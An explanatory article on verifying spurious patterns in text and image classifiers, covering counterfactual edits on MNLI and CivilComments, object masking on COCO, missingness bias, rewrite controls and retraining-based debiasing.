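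These effect sizes are hard to interpret because the edits removed several patterns at once. If a comment called Muslims stupid, the edit would remove both the religious word and the insult, and the whole effect would count towards each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe their figures as upper limits on what each pattern contributes. For CivilComments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT, and interjections failed.

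They used only joint removal on MNLI, where the patterns overlap heavily. Three of the ten rules measure shared words in different ways, so confirming all three is closer to one finding than three.

Removing one pattern at a time has its own weakness. If a comment contains two insults and either would be enough for the model to call it toxic, deleting just one may not change the prediction, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters. It is safer to run both versions of the test and look at cases where they disagree.

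### Retraining against the confirmed patterns

If a model's mistakes come from a pattern, training it not to use the pattern should reduce those mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with BERT on HANS, the test set in which word overlap doesn't reveal the answer. They trained BERT together with a small model whose only input was whether each rule was true of the example, so learning the same patterns in BERT did less to reduce the training loss. They also gave more weight to examples that went against the patterns. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about a point.

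Some of that gain did not depend on GPT-4o's proposals. A simpler version of the same training, using the ten single words most strongly linked to the labels, reached 60.5% in one run, while UNMASK's rules averaged 63.8% over three runs.

For CivilComments, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities). Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by the confirmed rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. For RoBERTa, balancing by all ten rules raised it from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study did about as well (70.1%) with the same kind of retraining, but it used groups that people had labelled by hand instead of rules.

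These gains support the rules as a set but provide little evidence about the value of the edits. When the researchers left out interjections, the one pattern that failed the stricter test, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8% instead of 70.7%. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Hiding the people in tennis photographs

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used a similar test on images. They trained a classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people had outlined each object. In photographs that contained both a tennis racket and a person, they covered the people with grey boxes and left the racket visible. The classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

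The result was similar in unedited photographs, where the model recognised 86.6% of rackets when people were present but only 41.2% when they were not. A grey box is unnatural, and photographs without people may differ in other ways, such as how large the racket appears. Because the two comparisons have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the model relies on people to recognise rackets.

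A saliency map could have been misleading here. In one photograph, the map made it look as if the model wasn't using the person. But the model didn't detect the racket when the researchers removed the person, and it still detected a racket when they removed the racket.

Plumb and colleagues ran the test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 for which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these were negative patterns. For example, a cat in the picture made the model less likely to detect a tie. In another pair, the model used people to detect toothbrushes, although people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest of the collection.

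UNMASK would have discarded the toothbrush pattern at the first filter because the data lacked a link. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets with strong links between 13 pairs of objects, the models showed little sign of relying on the link for five of the pairs.

Their search could cover only objects that someone had outlined, so it would not have tested a copyright tag or a watermark unless someone had outlined those too.

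### When the edit itself changes the prediction

A model may change its answer because an edited image looks strange, rather than because the hidden object mattered. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the results. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important squares first. As they covered more of the image, the model started to classify the black squares, and its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

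A common way to check an explanation is to cover the regions it marks as important and see how quickly the prediction changes. This check can make a bad explanation look good. With ResNet-50, covering randomly chosen regions changed the prediction about as quickly as covering the regions the explanation marked.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate pieces, were much less affected. Jain and colleagues could leave pieces out instead of painting over them, and the predictions mostly stayed the same. For other networks, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a simple linear correction to the model's class scores, which reduced the problem in its experiments.

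A tester without such tools needs a random edit of the same size as a control. Plumb and colleagues report that hiding an object changed their model's answer 10.0% of the time on average, so grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the 63% for people and rackets. But people often fill much of a photograph, and a bigger box may change the answer more often. Boxes of the same size placed elsewhere in the same photographs would have been a stricter control.

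For text, a suitable control is a paraphrase that changes as many words as the targeted edit but leaves the pattern intact. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses such paraphrases. Matching is easy when the edit swaps one word, such as a word for the patient's gender in a medical question, but much harder for long rewrites. One edit that made a question more colourful took 222 word-level changes, and after 50 attempts the closest paraphrase had only 142. A control that changes too little makes the targeted edit look more important than it is.

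Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the model under study, a reward model that scores the quality of a text, gave the corrected reviews higher scores. Anyone comparing the originals with the rewrites would have wrongly concluded that beginning with a vowel lowered a review's score.

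Their solution is to rewrite every text twice, first removing the pattern and then putting it back, and to compare the two rewritten versions. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after both rewrites, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. This works if the unwanted changes are about the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava compared edited texts with the originals, so some of their measured changes may come from GPT-4o's tidier writing. The tiny changes for film reviews suggest that editing alone doesn't always change a prediction, but sentence pairs may be more sensitive.

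Edits can also differ in subtler ways. Matton and colleagues point out that changing a pattern in one direction may take a small, natural substitution, while changing it in the other takes a longer, more awkward rewrite. They suggest using a language model to compute how probable each version is. If one kind of edit is nearly always much less probable than the other, the edits may differ in more than the pattern. They note that bad edits can also pass this check.

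### When the edit changes the meaning, or leaves the pattern in place

Ravuru and Srivastava had one reviewer check 100 accepted edits, and 94 had kept the correct label (49 of 50 for CivilComments and 45 of 50 for MNLI). The five MNLI failures were borderline because the edit had softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

Even a few such cases could matter when the measured effect is small. Suppose one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a perfect model lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points each time. The average change over all the edits would be −8 points, about the same as the result for negation words. The real failures were milder, so they probably explain only part of the effect. Repeating the test with only the edits that a person had approved would show how much.

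An edit can also make the rule false without removing the pattern. In an example from the paper, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited version says the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The rule is now false, since "cannot" isn't among its 21 words, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", the test will underestimate BERT's reliance on negation. GPT-4o's instructions did forbid synonyms, but this sentence is hard to contradict without negating something.

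### Why retraining without the examples is a different test

Editing an input tests what the existing model does. Removing training examples and retraining, as Han and colleagues did with their most influential sentence pairs, tests how the data shape a new model, so it doesn't confirm a pattern in the existing one.

Retraining a model without the examples that contain a pattern may not show whether the original model relied on that pattern. Suppose someone deletes every contradiction with a negation word from MNLI and trains BERT again. The new model might recognise contradictions by some other clue and give the same answers, even if the original model relied on negation. Its answers could also change even if the original ignored negation, because the deletion alters the mix of labels, as it may have done in Han and colleagues' test.

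Blacking out part of every training image and retraining raises the same issue. Jain and colleagues found that this retraining makes ResNet-50 much less sensitive to missing regions, because black squares are no longer unusual. But a cow classifier retrained on photographs with the grass blacked out might learn the shape of cows, so its good results wouldn't show that the original classifier had used shape.

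Training on edited images can create a new spurious pattern. If grey boxes appear only in tennis photographs where they hide the people, a grey box perfectly predicts a racket. Plumb and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding equal numbers of edited images with and without the object to be recognised.

The edit tests more directly whether the model relies on a pattern. Retraining is still the right way to test which examples taught the model that pattern, or whether deleting them would fix it.

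### Deciding whether a confirmed pattern is illegitimate

A clean edit with good controls can show that a model uses negation, but not that using it is a mistake. Joshi and colleagues contrast negation with the name of a film's director. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name in a review shouldn't change its sentiment, so any change in the prediction is a fault. But if a premise says that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow", the word "not" makes the pair a contradiction. As with word overlap, a good model uses the word but doesn't treat it as enough by itself to predict a contradiction.

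Trying to erase a pattern completely can therefore harm the model. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the confirmed MNLI patterns, accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by about 15 points.

Plumb and colleagues leave it to the user to label each confirmed pattern as spurious or valid. They add that a spurious pattern may not be worth fixing if the data will never change. About 99% of the COCO photographs with a tennis racket also contain a person. Relying on the person to detect the racket could be harmless in a program that sorts pictures of tennis matches, but it would be a serious fault in one that looks for lost rackets.

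The toxicity patterns need the same judgement. A model that rates a comment as more toxic because it mentions Muslims will wrongly flag people describing their own lives. But the largest effect in the study was for words like "idiot" and "stupid", which UNMASK lists as a spurious pattern alongside the religious words. Calling someone an idiot is a large part of what most people mean by a toxic comment, so a moderator would probably want the model to keep using those words, while learning that "I felt like an idiot" doesn't insult anyone else.
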